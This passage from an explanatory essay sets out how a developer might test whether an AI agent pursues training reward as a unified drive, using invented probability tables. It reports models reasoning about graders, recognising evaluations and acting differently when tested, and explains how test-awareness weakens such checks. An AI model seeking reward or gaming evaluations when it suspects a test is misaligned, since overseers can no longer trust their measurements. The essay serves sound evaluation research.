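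Even when an internal change affects behaviour widely, that doesn't show that the agent has a general goal. *How's it going?* (2026) found that very simple reward signals could broadly change a language model's behaviour through a representation the model already had, which resembled a sense of how well things were going, though it doesn't claim that the model experiences anything. A shift in something like mood could change behaviour in many environments without giving the model a goal.

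Anthropic has suppressed a representation closer to reward-seeking, Claude Fable 5's representation of a grader. Højmark and colleagues report that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. According to Anthropic's system card, most of the changes were in superficial habits of style and presentation, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training. These results are good evidence that thoughts about grading cause some of the model's rewarded behaviour, but not that they control most of it.

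### Combining the evidence

The developer of the invented agent can now combine four results by extending the likelihood-ratio rule from two hypotheses to three. The hypotheses are a unified drive, heuristics with a new shared capability, and heuristics alone. All the probabilities in the table below are invented, and the last column gives the probability of a unified drive after each result.

| | Unified drive | Heuristics with shared capability | Heuristics alone | Probability of a unified drive |
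|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| The training curve jumps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 22% |
| Many environments jump together | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 34% |
| The agent mostly meets the success condition in conflict tests | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Behaviour follows changed beliefs about the grader | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 92% |

For the first result, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the probability of a jump, which gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16. These add up to 0.46, and 0.10 is 22% of that. For each later row, the developer multiplies the products by that row's probabilities. After the fourth result they are 0.0512, 0.0042 and 0.0003, so the unified drive has 92% of the total.

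The second result lowers the probability of heuristics alone from 35% to 7%, but it makes a shared capability the leading explanation, at 59%. The conflict tests then lower the probability of a shared capability to 24%. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence for a unified drive than either would be alone, because each counts mainly against a different rival explanation.

The jump itself contributes almost nothing. If it were equally likely under all three hypotheses, the final figure would still round to 92%.

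The joint jump is stronger evidence of a unified drive here than in the earlier estimate, because the figures in the table put its probability without such a drive at about 20% rather than 30%. These figures apply only if the developer has already ruled out causes outside the agent, such as a new grader or a change in the training settings.

If the agent had mostly followed the cues in the conflict tests, the probability of a unified drive would have fallen from 34% to 11%. If it had passed those tests but ignored the changed beliefs about its grader, the probability would have fallen from 74% to 41%. The second drop is too large if the drive might aim at the developer's intentions, because an agent with that drive should ignore the grader.

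The final probability also depends on the starting one. A developer who started by giving a unified drive only a 5% chance, and split the rest equally, would end at about 70%.

A more serious problem is that the table omits mixed agents, such as one that pursues success in coding environments and follows cues elsewhere. Suppose the developer gives mixed agents a starting probability of 0.2, taken equally from the two kinds of heuristics, and the four results have probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for a mixed agent. The final probability of a unified drive then drops from 92% to 68%, and a mixed agent accounts for most of the rest. To distinguish a unified drive from a mixed agent, the developer needs conflict tests and belief tests outside coding.

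### When the tests are not independent

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier results. For example, the 0.7 for a joint jump has to be the probability that many environments jump together given that the average has jumped.

The last two results are especially likely to be related. Few agents without a unified drive pass the conflict tests, and some of those that do may have a strong habit of looking for scoring criteria whenever they write code. That habit would help them pass the conflict tests and would also make them follow the grader's preferences in the belief test. If 60% of the agents that passed without a unified drive followed the grader, instead of the 20% in the table, the final probability would be 79%. If 80% did, the belief test would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 74%.

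Repeating the same kind of test causes a similar problem. One successful conflict test multiplies the odds favoring a unified drive over heuristics with a shared capability by 0.8/0.15, or about 5. Three independent successes would multiply them by about 150. But if all three tests put the success condition in the first line of the instructions, an agent that always obeys the first line would pass all of them, so the second and third successes would add very little evidence. Tests that present the success condition in different ways are more nearly independent.

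### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may do what it thinks the tester wants, even if it would otherwise act differently. Højmark and colleagues met this problem when they tried a version of their method that needed fewer resources and stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. It worked on a model instructed to please one party above all others. With o3, it detected a leaning towards the grader at both the early and the late checkpoint, but the leaning didn't grow during training and often shrank.

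Some of the models' written reasoning suggests why. One model decided to follow the users because it thought graders would reward that choice, so a desire to please the grader produced behaviour that looked like indifference to it. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which could have reduced the gap even if the model did not suspect a test.

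Teaching the preferences through documents removes this cue from the prompt. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses for signs that a model doubted what it had learned, and found one, in which the model considered that the information might be a distraction. They could detect only written doubts, and they aren't sure the method will keep working on more capable models.

For the invented agent, suppose that any agent that recognises a test gives the result expected from a unified drive 80% of the time, whatever is going on inside it. The final probability then depends on how often the agent recognises the two kinds of test:

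| What the agent recognises | Final probability of a unified drive |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of test | 92% |
| Conflict tests, with a 50% chance | 78% |
| Each kind with a 50% chance, independently | 58% |
| Both kinds or neither, with a 50% chance of each | 50% |
| Both kinds, always | 34% |

In the second row, an agent with heuristics and a shared capability passes the conflict tests with probability 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.475, instead of 0.15. The figure in the fourth row is lower than in the third because an agent that recognizes one test can also recognize the other, which makes the two results less independent. In the last row, the conflict and belief tests provide no evidence, so the developer has only the 34% from the joint jump.

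An agent can also get better at recognising conflict tests during training, as the growth of o3's reasoning about evaluation suggests. Its success share would then rise between checkpoints even if its behaviour in ordinary tasks stayed the same. To check for this, the developer can put the same conflicts into tasks that closely resemble the agent's normal work. If the success share rises only in the obvious tests, the agent has probably learned to recognise them.
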